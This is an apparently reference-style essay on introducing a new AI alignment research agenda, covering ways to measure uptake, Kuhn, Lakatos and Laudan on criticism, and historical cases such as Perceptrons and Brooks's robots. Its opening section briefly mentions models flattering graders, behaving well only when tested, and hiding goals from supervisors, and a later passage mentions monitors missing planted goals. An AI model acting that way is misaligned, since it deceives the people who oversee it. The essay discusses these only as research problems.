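# Leading with critique or with constructive work: how to introduce a new alignment research agenda

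## What an alignment agenda is, and what leading with critique or construction means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train a modern model on examples and on scores for its answers instead of specifying its goals directly. A model can earn good scores for the wrong reasons, for instance by flattering its graders or by behaving well only when it can tell that it is being tested. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an overview from March 2026, describes models that have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. So people keep proposing new lines of work, and each proposal has to draw researchers away from other work.

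A research agenda has a stated problem, a proposed way of attacking it, and next steps that several people could take up. The next steps distinguish it from an opinion or a single finished paper.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in an annual survey of the field, shows all of this in a few lines. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The problem is to catch safety failures such as hidden goals. The method is to use light tools, namely probing and steering. Probing means training a small classifier to read some property off the network's internal activity, and steering means pushing that activity in a chosen direction and watching how the behaviour changes. Researchers test the tools on stand-in tasks where they can measure success, and the next step is to turn the ones that work into monitors and controls.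 The entry also contains a mild criticism, because it recommends this approach "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering", which many other interpretability researchers are attempting. Anyone launching the agenda would have to decide how strongly to state that criticism and where to put it.

### Four ways to open

That launch could take four forms. In *critique alone*, the proposer argues only that complete reverse-engineering will not be ready in time. In *critique then proposal*, the same argument fills most of the document and the probing tasks come at the end. In *proposal then critique*, the proposer first presents a probe that picks out a hidden goal in a test model, with the code attached, and then explains why reverse-engineering had missed it. In *proposal alone*, the proposer presents the probe and the code without discussing anyone else's work. The first two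 are critique-first because they rely mainly on the argument against reverse-engineering, and the last two are construction-first because they rely mainly on the probe.

Almost every proposal contains both critique and construction, so this report classifies each agenda by its first public document. If most of that document argues against named approaches, the agenda counts as critique-first; otherwise it counts as construction-first. The report also notes whether an outsider could use something in the document within a year, such as a method, a dataset, code, or a problem stated precisely enough to start on. This needs a separate note because a mostly critical paper can still contain an excellent problem, and a wholly positive one may only announce an agenda.

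The rule and the labels it produces are original to this reference. Neither of the surveys described below sorts agendas by how they opened, and nobody has checked whether a second reader would assign the same labels. A few things about it are awkward:

- "Named" excludes the general complaint that alignment is unsolved, which nearly everyone in the field makes.
- "Most of it" measures weight, so a paper with one fierce page of criticism and ten pages of method counts as construction-first even though a reader meets the criticism first.
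- The test of usefulness invites hindsight. Once outsiders have picked up a method it seems obvious that they could have, and then the label merely restates the outcome that it should help to explain. The only protection is to judge by what the document contained on the day it came out.

Some agendas have no first document. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* says that an agenda may be unified by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its examples range from Anthropic's tightly organised work on circuits inside networks to an "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious" effort that it labels iterative alignment. Nobody launched iterative alignment, so it has no opening to code as critique or construction. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), calls the agenda "an odd unit" and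 says that using it leaves out exploratory research and anything else without a manifesto.

### Attention, uptake and correctness

An opening can "work" in several senses, including attention and uptake. Attention means that people read, discuss, upvote or cite the work. Uptake means that people outside the group that proposed the agenda use its ideas or methods. A sharp attack on a popular method can get attention without uptake, for example by filling a comment thread for a week without changing what any of its readers work on.

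Whether an agenda or its critics are correct is a separate question from how many people work on it. Iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through further rounds of training on its outputs, is an example. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists more than 500 full-time staff as working on it "in some sense", the review's largest figure for any agenda, along with eight general critiques of it. The headcount does not refute those critiques, because AI companies have products to sell and would need people to adjust their models' behaviour whether or not the approach holds up for much stronger systems. The continued existence of those jobs also doesn't show that the critics reasoned badly, since they could be right and still have no control over hiring.

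### Measuring uptake

The most direct measure of uptake is the number of papers on the agenda written by people outside the group that proposed it. Who counts as outside is blurry, because students and visiting fellows move between groups every few months. The count also includes papers by opponents. For example, Arb Research lists *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* among the critiques of sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's internal activity into many rarely active features, meant to be easier to interpret). The paper counts as uptake by the definition above, because nobody could have written it without using sparse autoencoders.

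Lists of associated names are a worse measure than counts of papers. The names beside the pragmatic interpretability entry include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, and either may be listed for an essay rather than a programme of experiments. Citations mostly track attention, as does the disruption index, a citation measure discussed under "Choosing a first result that others will use".

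Staff numbers are a better measure of commitment than citations, because a salary is harder to give. But the published figures are rough guesses. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 full-time equivalents work on making openly released models safer, so an agenda could grow ninefold without leaving that range. Definitions also shift between editions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists "1000+" people on iterative alignment, about twice the figure given a year later, and it is hard to believe that the companies cut those teams in half. Staff counts can also overstate uptake, because a laboratory that proposes an agenda may assign forty of its own people to it without anyone else adopting it.

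Reuse of tools is good evidence when it happens. For example, the 2025 survey lists an open-source replication by Connor Kissane and colleagues of an Anthropic method for comparing two models' internals. Nobody seems to keep a count of such cases across agendas, so the evidence is anecdotal. People can also adopt useful software with no interest in the agenda that produced it.

Unlike the other measures, teaching material and training places show what newcomers will be working on in a year or two. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collected the projects and mentor streams that four fellowships had advertised and labelled each by research theme, reasoning that a fellowship project is "more like a bet than a menu". Because this method counts what mentors offer, an agenda whose founders enjoy mentoring will score well even if the fellows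 all go on to other things.

The 2024 survey listed publicly announced funding for each agenda, including $74,000 for Simplex, a small group applying mathematics from physics to interpretability, and $4 billion for Anthropic, with a note that the fraction going to safety was unknown. Those two figures can't be sensibly compared, and the 2025 edition dropped funding figures. Funding is also concentrated. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for the 2025 survey, appears in many of the entries, so a grant often reflects the judgement of a few people at a single organisation.

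None of these is strong evidence of uptake on its own. An agenda with outside papers, outside users of its tools and fellows who stay on has probably achieved uptake. One with only staff or only money may just have a wealthy parent organization.

### How many people there are to win over

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and about 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical work includes alignment and neighbouring areas such as security and testing. The non-technical work is policy, governance and advocacy.

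The author listed every organisation they could find, with its founding year, and estimated its staff from its team page, LinkedIn and published output, though they call each final number an intuitive guess. For the technical side, this gave 629 people at 70 organisations. Of these, 67 organisations with 604 people were still active. An exponential curve fitted the history best, with technical staff growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%.

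Readers pointed out that the model credits each organisation with its present size from the day it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The author agreed that this makes the early figures too high. Real growth was therefore probably faster than the curve shows. One commenter noticed that successive versions of the estimate had always revised past figures upwards, and reckoned that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low, which would put technical staff between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that the upward revision came partly from including more organisations and partly from changing the model, which weakens the commenter's extrapolation but doesn't refute it.

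A rougher guess from outside the field is of the same order of magnitude. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation only one category, so its total headcount is more trustworthy than its category counts. It puts all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, for example, although Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at the company and interpretability is only one of them. The category counts are therefore a poor guide to which agenda is winning.

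Dividing the total of 600 people evenly among the roughly 70 agendas in the Shallow Review would give each agenda eight or nine. The real distribution is far from even, but judging by that average, five outsiders taking up a new agenda would probably be a respectable result.

### How the Shallow Review works

The Shallow Review is the closest thing the field has to a register of agendas. The 2025 edition, the third, covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research gathered more than 3,000 links to papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all work by about 120 known researchers, and posts from the two main discussion forums. A language model sorted the links first, then the team reviewed them by hand and kept about 800. They spent around two hours on each entry and asked ten friends to read the draft and fifty specialists to quickly check their own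 areas.

A typical entry gives a one-sentence summary, a "theory of change" (how the work would reduce danger if it succeeded), some names, the funders, a range for full-time staff, the year's outputs and standing critiques. Most entries also say which of thirteen core problems the agenda might help with. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts the agendas under each problem. It lists 29 for the risk that a model's goals carry over wrongly to new situations, 26 for the risk that a very capable system fools its human supervisors, and none for the worry that any plan good enough to prevent catastrophe would be too complex for people to check. A newcomer to a crowded problem has dozens of named approaches to argue against and may have to explain why another is worth having. Leading with critique is hardly an option on a problem with no listed agendas, because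 there is little to criticize.

The critiques column in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is the most relevant one for studying the effects of criticism, but it is also the least reliable. The team searched for critiques through forum backlinks, Google Scholar and by hand. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety still describes technical critiques as "somewhat rare" and its coverage of them as "likely severely lacking". An empty field may mean that an agenda is sound, or that nobody tried to critique it. The published page also listed at least one critique that did not exist. Someone from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that three of the paper titles in that entry were made up, apparently by a language model, and that its only critique linked to a placeholder address. The entry now has real titles and an empty critiques field.

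The 2025 edition came out on 17 December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though it may not be due yet. A member of the team wrote under the 2025 edition that they were thinking of updating the listing in real time instead of annually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, is more recent, but it is organized by kind of task, from evaluating systems to verifying that they work as specified, rather than by agenda. The 2025 survey is still the one to use for finding out who is working on what and which objections their work faces.

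### Missing failures and mixed-up causes

Few agendas can be used to compare openings. Of the 70 or so listed, many have no identifiable first document, and others are too young to judge. With five agendas on each side, changing the verdict on one moves that side's success rate by twenty percentage points.

The failures are also hard to find. Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but the 2025 edition has only two entries and omits those from the 2024 edition, such as the agent foundations work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (mathematical theory of what a goal-directed agent is). The growth analysis shows three closures among 70 technical organisations since 2000. That is implausibly few for a field made up largely of small start-ups and grant-funded groups. More likely, groups that folded early never got onto the list. A proposal that three people read and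 nobody pursued will be in neither source. If critique-first and construction-first proposals are abandoned early at different rates, these records would not show it.

The effect of the opening is also hard to separate from everything else about a launch. A well-known researcher will find readers with either kind of opening. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes its 2025 categories as "less charisma-based" than the previous year's, which implies that the field had been sorting agendas partly by who led them. Employers matter too, since a proposal from inside Anthropic starts with colleagues and computing power, whereas Orthogonal, a theory group in the same staff table, consists of one person. An agenda launched in 2025 also had about twice as many potential recruits as one launched in 2022, however it opened.

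The hardest of these to correct for is that proposers don't choose their openings at random. People who have a working result tend to lead with it, and those without one yet can only lead with an argument. If the agendas that opened with results later attract more followers, the reason may be that they had results. In that case, advising someone without a result to "lead with construction" would not help them much.

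## Deciding whether criticism needs an alternative

Someone who thinks an alignment method is failing, but has nothing better to offer, can publish the criticism now or wait until they have a replacement. Lawyers and economists have a common slogan that favours waiting, "it takes a theory to beat a theory". The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos made the best-known arguments for something like it, though neither went as far as the slogan.

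### Kuhn: scientists keep a failing theory until they have another

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" to mean the theory, methods and model solutions that a scientific community takes for granted. Ordinary research, which Kuhn called normal science, consists of solving puzzles within the paradigm. Some results never fit, and scientists mostly set them aside. For example, for sixty years after Newton's original calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth) was only half the observed motion. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the law could stand, so a critic who had rejected the law in 1740 because of this discrepancy would have been mistaken.

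Sometimes an anomaly goes unresolved for so long that it causes a crisis, in which researchers try more and more divergent repairs and stop agreeing on what the paradigm is. Kuhn thought that a crisis could end in three ways: the old paradigm turns out to be able to handle the problem, researchers leave the problem for a later generation, or a new candidate appears and they argue over whether to accept it. In none of these do researchers drop the paradigm without replacing it. Kuhn wrote that the decision to reject one paradigm "is always simultaneously the decision to accept another".

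Part of this claim is a definition, although it reads like a historical finding. Kuhn accepts that some people have probably quit science because they couldn't tolerate a crisis, but he says that they rejected science itself. By that rule, no working scientist could be a counterexample. Kuhn partly concedes this when he predicts that the generalisation will come to look like a tautology. The weaker claim that remains is that people who stay in a field need something to work on, and a list of failures doesn't give them that. This seems roughly right, but it is about whether people will take up a criticism and has no bearing on whether the critic is correct.

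Kuhn also followed the advice himself. The historical examples in his book contradicted the view that scientists drop a theory when the facts go against it, but he expected defenders of that view to patch it, as scientists do with their theories. He thought the examples would be more than a minor irritant only if they helped a new account of science emerge, and he gives one in the rest of the book.

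### Lakatos: a rival has to predict more

Lakatos gave a stricter version in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave. It rests on the point that a failed prediction shows that at least one of a set of assumptions is false, but not which one. Lakatos imagines a thread that should break under any weight above one pound, yet holds a two-pound iron weight. The law about threads may be false, but the scales may also have been wrong, damp may have strengthened the thread, or a magnet hidden in the ceiling may have been pulling the weight up. Similarly, if an interpretability probe fails to find a hidden goal in a test model, its supporters can blame the training examples or the part of the network they probed.

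Lakatos therefore made falsification a comparison between theories. A theory T is falsified only when someone has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

1. T′ predicts new facts, which T makes improbable or rules out.
2. T′ explains whatever T had successfully explained.
3. Observation has confirmed some of the new predictions.

A similar test applies to whole research programmes, which are series of theories built around a "hard core" of assumptions that supporters agree to protect. A programme is progressive while its successive theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating when supporters only patch it after each surprise. According to Lakatos, there is enough reason to abandon a programme when a rival explains its successes and predicts more. Degeneration alone is not enough reason, and "purely negative, destructive criticism"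 cannot eliminate a programme.

Lakatos gives the search for the ether as an example. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether, and in 1881 Albert Michelson looked for the "ether wind" that the earth's motion ought to produce. He found none and announced that the theory of a stationary ether was wrong. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that the theory predicted only half the effect Michelson had calculated. Michelson never published a correction because he was discouraged by how little attention the work had received. A second experiment in 1887, with Edward Morley, also found almost nothing, and Lorentz adjusted the ether theory to fit. Physicists only came to regard the result as a great refutation about twenty-five years later, after Einstein's relativity had explained it and predicted much else.

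Lakatos chose the example to illustrate a view about when giving up is rational, so it is poor evidence about how often criticism fails. Lakatos also uses "rejection" narrowly, defining it in a footnote as deciding to stop working on a programme. People can also reject a method by ceasing to rely on it. If a company learns that its monitor misses half of the hidden goals planted in test models, it can stop relying on that monitor in release decisions, and Lakatos's argument gives it no reason to wait for a better monitor before doing so.

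Lakatos also doesn't require a new programme to have already beaten its rivals. He thinks a "budding" programme should be sheltered for a while from a powerful established rival, and that competition should start early. This helps anyone proposing a new alignment agenda, but it also helps the agendas they criticize, since most are only a few years old and their supporters can ask for shelter too. Lakatos sets no time limit, so a defender can always say that the programme needs another two years, and it is hard to show by his standards that this is unreasonable.

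### Laudan: working on a theory before accepting it

Much of this difficulty comes from treating what to believe and what to work on as one decision. Larry Laudan separated them in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means spending time developing it. A scientist can reasonably pursue a theory they don't yet accept. Nyrup, whose doctoral thesis covers the history of this distinction, dates it to after Lakatos.

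*Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) gives the rule that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any rival, where progress is measured by how effectively its theories solve problems over time. A young tradition that has solved few problems can therefore be worth pursuing if it is now solving them faster than its rivals.

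On this view, a proposer needs to show only that their approach has begun to solve problems at a good rate, not that it is true or that the established one is false. One small result could do more for recruitment than a long refutation. But a brand-new agenda has no rate of progress, because one solved problem doesn't establish a trend. Von Eckardt also criticised the rule, with a dispute about whether cognitive science was worth pursuing in mind.

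The rule would also send everyone to whichever tradition was moving fastest. The essay *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* explains the philosopher Philip Kitcher's objection to that kind of crowding. When the evidence slightly favours one of two theories, each scientist may be rational to believe it and work on it, but the community is more likely to reach the truth if some members work on the other. So a proposer who wants five people to try something needs a much weaker argument than one who wants the whole field to stop what it is doing.

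### Criticism with nothing to offer in exchange

Some of the slogan's sharpest opponents are lawyers. Tushnet (2023), in *Does it really take a Theory to beat a Theory?*, attacks its use as a defence of originalism, the doctrine that judges should read the US Constitution according to its original meaning. Tushnet takes the slogan to imply that originalists win because they are working on whatever flaws their theory has, while their opponents have no theory. That argument would protect any theory, however bad, and Tushnet replies that some theories never reach a minimum level of plausibility. Posner, in *Response to Will's response to my class 4 comments*, sees "an element of truth" in the slogan but agrees that some theories are bad enough to condemn without comparing them with anything.

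Tushnet adds that a theory can collapse under its own repairs, and gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, with its increasingly elaborate circles upon circles. This argument is weaker, because Kuhn used the same episode to argue the opposite. Most astronomers in the early sixteenth century still expected ordinary adjustments to fix Ptolemy's system. Copernicus treated the problems as fundamental, and he had another system to offer.

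The better argument is that the alternative to a bad theory may be no theory. Tushnet says that for generations American judges combined text, history, precedent and practical sense without ranking them. In *Wood v. United States* (1936), for instance, the Supreme Court allowed federal employees to serve on criminal juries in Washington, D.C., after Chief Justice Hughes considered English practice, earlier rulings and the burden that excluding so many residents would put on everyone else. Tushnet regards this as ordinary good lawyering. A critic of an ambitious alignment method could likewise recommend going back to a mixture of testing and caution. The analogy is limited, though, because judges have to decide the case with or without a theory, whereas researchers who give up their agenda must find another one or leave the field.

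In psychology the cost of protecting published work became hard to ignore. The psychologist Susan Fiske had objected to people using social media to attack published research. Gelman (2016), in *What has happened down here is the winds have changed*, saw this as an instance of a "research incumbency rule", under which an article gets the benefit of the doubt once it is in print. Many prominent findings in psychology had by then failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Someone who repeats an experiment and finds no effect often has no rival theory, because there may be nothing to explain. Requiring one would keep the failed replication out of print and leave other people building on the original. (Whether they stop building on it once the failure is published is a separate matter, which citation studies of criticism address.)

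The two sides are mostly addressing different questions. A critic can show that a method fails, or give people good reason to stop relying on it, without offering an alternative, but usually needs one to get the people working on that method to work on something else.

### Whether Kuhn's claim covers alignment

Kuhn's claim holds only once a field has found its first paradigm. Replying to critics in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he described "proto-sciences", fields that produce testable conclusions but have not yet matured, such as chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences in 1970. These fields, he argued, need "incessant criticism and continual striving for a fresh start". His advice to work on the puzzles and leave the foundations alone applies only to mature fields.

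On this account, a field matures when it has a theory and techniques that meet four conditions. They make concrete predictions about some range of phenomena. The predictions succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. The techniques are based on the theory, which justifies them, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to improve them. Improving them is hard enough to occupy very talented people.

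Alignment research clearly meets the last condition and partly meets the first, since a probe either flags a model with a planted goal or it doesn't. It does worst on theory, because researchers have no shared account of why training gives a model one goal and not another, and the field's main survey lists some seventy agendas. Alignment is therefore probably a proto-science in Kuhn's sense, and anyone who quotes Kuhn to silence a critic of alignment work is misapplying him. However, some agendas inside the field behave like small paradigms. People who use sparse autoencoders share tools and open problems, and they will tend to see a bad result as one more puzzle. A critic of a widely used method like that may meet the resistance Kuhn described, even though the field as a whole has no paradigm.

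Kuhn did not think that criticism alone would bring a proto-science to maturity, and claimed to know no method that would. But the comparison of astronomy with astrology in the same volume suggests what makes criticism useful. Astronomers and astrologers both made failed predictions, but astronomers could respond by rechecking old observations, taking new measurements or adjusting the geometry. An astrologer's failure gave nobody anything to work on because it had too many possible causes, most of them beyond the astrologer's control, such as not knowing the minute of someone's birth. By this standard, "monitoring won't work on very capable models" resembles the astrologer's failure. By contrast, "this monitor stops working when we train the model on these thousand examples, which we have released" gives readers a puzzle, and its author doesn't have to know the solution.

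Kuhn gave similar advice about the physicist David Bohm, who was dissatisfied with standard quantum theory. Kuhn shared his dissatisfaction but thought that focusing only on the theory's paradoxes would almost certainly fail. He thought someone would first have to connect them to a concrete technical puzzle in current physics.

Three episodes are old enough to test these claims against long-run outcomes. All three are famous, so they are a biased sample that leaves out critics and builders whom everyone ignored.

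### Perceptrons

The perceptron was an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt's training rule was guaranteed to find suitable weights if any existed.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that for some tasks no suitable weights exist. The simplest case is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The four possible inputs then impose four requirements:

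- both inputs off, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, output 1: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, output 1: w₂ > θ
- both on, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth. Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that receive an image through a layer of fixed detectors. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector receives input from every point in the image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that receive input from more points as the image grows.

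These theorems concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with a second layer can compute exclusive or. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit fires only when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this in 1969, but had no good way to train the middle units. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

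Many readers mistook the guess for a result. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran wrote in 1996 that, according to the "official history", Minsky and Papert had shown that progress in neural networks was impossible, so researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence by manipulating explicit symbols and rules. As symbolic AI became an institution, with its own leaders and system for allocating money, the story helped to justify its position. Researchers closer to the work had interpreted the evidence in several ways, and people rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

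*Perceptrons* was mainly a critique of neural networks, and the critics already had a rival programme in symbolic AI. That programme dated from the mid-1950s, and by 1969, when the book was published, it had working programs, several laboratories and money from the US defence department. Few people worked on neural networks for more than a decade afterwards, which makes the book look like the best example of pure criticism stopping a research programme. But a student put off neural networks by the book could join Minsky's group instead, so the case fits Kuhn and Lakatos better than it fits the idea that a refutation is enough.

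The revival fits them too. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a clear demonstration of backpropagation, which trains networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Others, including Paul Werbos in 1974, had found versions of it earlier. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive or and on the odd-or-even problem, answering the old criticism with a method that any reader could program. Researchers took it up within a couple of years.

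Some of the delay had other causes. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, blames hardware. Early computers reused a small amount of expensive circuitry for everything, while a neural network needs many units and connections at once, so special machines for training networks would have been unaffordable. This helps to explain why large, useful networks came late, but not why so few people tried small ones. A network for exclusive or needs only three units, and a computer of the 1970s could have trained it. The missing training method and the shift of funding both seem to have mattered more. The approach also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971.

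Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but their guess about many-layered networks was badly wrong, and such networks now underlie all the leading AI models. A critic can only partly avoid the same trouble, because Minsky and Papert labeled their guess as a guess and readers ignored the label.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, started with a working machine. Most mobile robots then used their sensors to build an internal model of the world, planned a route through the model and then moved, often very slowly. In 1986 Brooks published an alternative called the subsumption architecture, which divides control into layers that all run at once. The bottom layer steers the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and the one above that picks distant places to head for. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer fails, the lower ones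 keep working. Builders could therefore test a simple robot in a real room before adding more layers.

Brooks's group then built a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices and a six-legged one that walked over rough ground. Brooks published his best-known polemics after that: *Elephants Don't Play Chess* in 1990, then *Intelligence without Representation* and *Intelligence without Reason* in 1991. He argued that much of AI had gone wrong by studying abstract reasoning apart from bodies and surroundings, and that a robot has little need for an internal model because "the world is its own best model".

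The critique and the design overlapped more than the publication dates suggest. The 1986 paper already criticised the sense-model-plan approach, and a version of *Intelligence without Representation* was circulating in 1987. Still, the first public document was mainly a design, and robots existed before most readers saw the broader critique. By Laudan's standard, the approach was worth pursuing early on because it was quickly solving problems that had held up other robots, even though nobody knew whether it would lead to human-like intelligence.

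Students at MIT joined, followed by groups elsewhere, including engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who tried similar controls on small rover prototypes. In 1990 Brooks co-founded the company that became iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002. His general case against representation did less well. The philosopher David Kirsh argued in 1991 that many human abilities need concepts and could not come from adding more reflexes. During the 1990s roboticists increasingly put a planner on top of Brooks-style reactive layers, and later came to depend on detailed maps. By 2015 iRobot was selling a Roomba that mapped the home it cleaned. Engineers largely used the layers without accepting the case against representation.

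It is hard to say how much the opening contributed. Processors and sensors had become cheap enough for a small group to build several robots, and a professor at MIT had students and grants. Many people in AI were also disappointed with existing methods by the late 1980s, so the polemics had a receptive audience.

### Chomsky and Skinner

Linguists and psychologists often remember Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner as the paper that ended behaviourism, the programme of explaining behaviour through stimuli, responses and rewards without appeal to inner mental processes. Chomsky had published *Syntactic Structures* two years earlier.

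*Syntactic Structures* treats a grammar as a set of explicit rules that should generate all the sentences of a language and nothing else. Chomsky argued that one simple kind of grammar, which produces a sentence word by word while passing through a finite number of states, cannot handle English, because English lets speakers nest one "if … then" inside another without limit. Most of the book develops a replacement, in which one set of rules builds basic structures and another transforms them, for instance from active to passive. A compact rule for English auxiliary verbs covers forms as different as "has eaten" and "might have been eating". Other linguists could try to write rules of the same kind for questions or for other languages, such as Turkish.

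Chomsky's review attacked Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957), which extended ideas from animal experiments to speech. Chomsky argued that "stimulus" and "response" have clear meanings in the laboratory, where the experimenter controls what the rat encounters and counts how often it presses the lever, but lose that clarity when applied to speech. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", and Skinner could attribute this to some subtle property of the painting. If the person had instead said that it clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have to name a different property. The theory can't predict what someone will say if the psychologist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response.

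Robert Lees, who worked with Chomsky at MIT, publicised *Syntactic Structures* in a long and enthusiastic review in 1957, which counts as attention from inside the group. Uptake came over the next few years, as linguists elsewhere began to write transformational grammars and MIT opened a doctoral programme that trained more linguists to do so. Some psychologists also took up the work, including George Miller, who with others tested whether a sentence took longer to understand when its grammar required more transformations. Early experiments looked encouraging and later ones did not, but by then many psychologists were studying how the mind processes language, and they carried on with other questions.

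There are good reasons not to credit the review alone. Karl Lashley had argued in 1951 that chains of stimulus and response could not explain the ordering of words or movements. Computers gave psychologists a respectable way to talk about internal processes, American universities were expanding, and the US military was funding language research at MIT. Behaviourism also survived the review. Kenneth MacCorquodale published a detailed defence of Skinner in 1970, and therapists still use *Verbal Behavior* to teach language to autistic children.

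The argument about the painting doesn't depend on transformational grammar, so a reader could have accepted it without having heard of *Syntactic Structures*. But a young psychologist persuaded by it in 1959 could go on to Miller's experiments. Ten years earlier, the same psychologist would have had a good objection to Skinner's theory but little to work on next.

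## Checking whether published criticism changes what others do

Kuhn and Lakatos argued from famous cases that scientists rarely abandon an approach because of criticism alone. Other researchers have since tested a narrower claim by measuring whether people cite a paper less after someone publicly criticises it, and how many of those who still cite it mention the criticism. Nearly all of these studies cover single papers in established sciences, so they apply to alignment agendas only indirectly.

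### Letters and comments

Critical letters are short papers that a journal publishes to criticise another paper, usually after an editor or referees have checked them. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 of them from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the physics journals of the American Physical Society (APS). This kind of published criticism should be the most likely to have an effect, because the journals are famous and most of the letters the team sampled contained substantial work, such as new data or a partial replication. Only 65% of the sampled *PNAS* letters were real criticism, a lower share than for the other journals.

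Prominent papers attracted a disproportionate share of the letters. If critics chose targets at random, the average target would be at the 50th percentile of its journal for early citations, but it was at the 68th in *PNAS* and the 54th in *Physical Review Letters*. Papers that drew on several disciplines or combined unusual sources also attracted somewhat more letters, though often because they had more citations to begin with. Chen and colleagues think the main reason is that a paper with more readers is more likely to have one who spots a fault and writes in. Editors may also prefer letters about famous papers, and the team had no data on rejected letters.

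To test whether critical letters harmed papers, the team matched each criticised paper with one that had received no letter but came from the same journal and field, appeared at about the same time, and had nearly the same number of citations when the letter came out. The team measured citation growth as a ratio, so a paper with 10 citations at the time of the letter and 40 three years later would score 4. In *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*, citations to the criticised papers and their matches grew at about the same rate. In the other APS journals, citations to the criticised papers grew very slightly faster, but the difference would not be significant under a stricter statistical test. The team also followed the papers' first and last authors for five years after the letter and found no change in how much they published or how often others cited their work.

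This is good evidence against a large average effect, but it leaves room for smaller or more varied ones. The partner papers had no letter, but someone may have criticised them in a blog post or another article. Some letters may have hurt the papers they criticised while others helped by drawing attention to them, and these effects would cancel out in the average. The team also excluded papers that journals later retracted, which removes any case where the criticism led to a retraction.

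Most readers seem never to have noticed the letters. In the first few years, about 10% of the papers citing a criticised article in the three general journals also cited the letter. For the APS journals it was about 15%, and both figures fell over time. The papers that cited both tended to be only somewhat closer in subject to the original. For *Nature* they averaged the 59th percentile of similarity, where 50 would mean no pattern. Chen and colleagues infer that specialists keep up with disputes in their own area, while people further away often copy references without checking for replies. But they couldn't observe who had read what, so some researchers who cited only the article may have read the letter and found it unconvincing.

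In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) studied a smaller sample in more detail. They read all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Most challenged an earlier paper in the journal by testing whether its results held up under a different analysis. After a comment came out, the original paper gained an average of 74 citations a year and the comment gained 7. On average, a comment received 14% as many citations as the paper it addressed, and none received more than 40%. The original authors also rarely cited the comments. They cited their own criticised work in 190 later papers, and only 22 of those also cited the comment.

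Many of the comments may have been minor. To check, the three economists rated whether anyone citing the original paper should also cite the comment. Restricting the analysis to the more serious comments made little difference.

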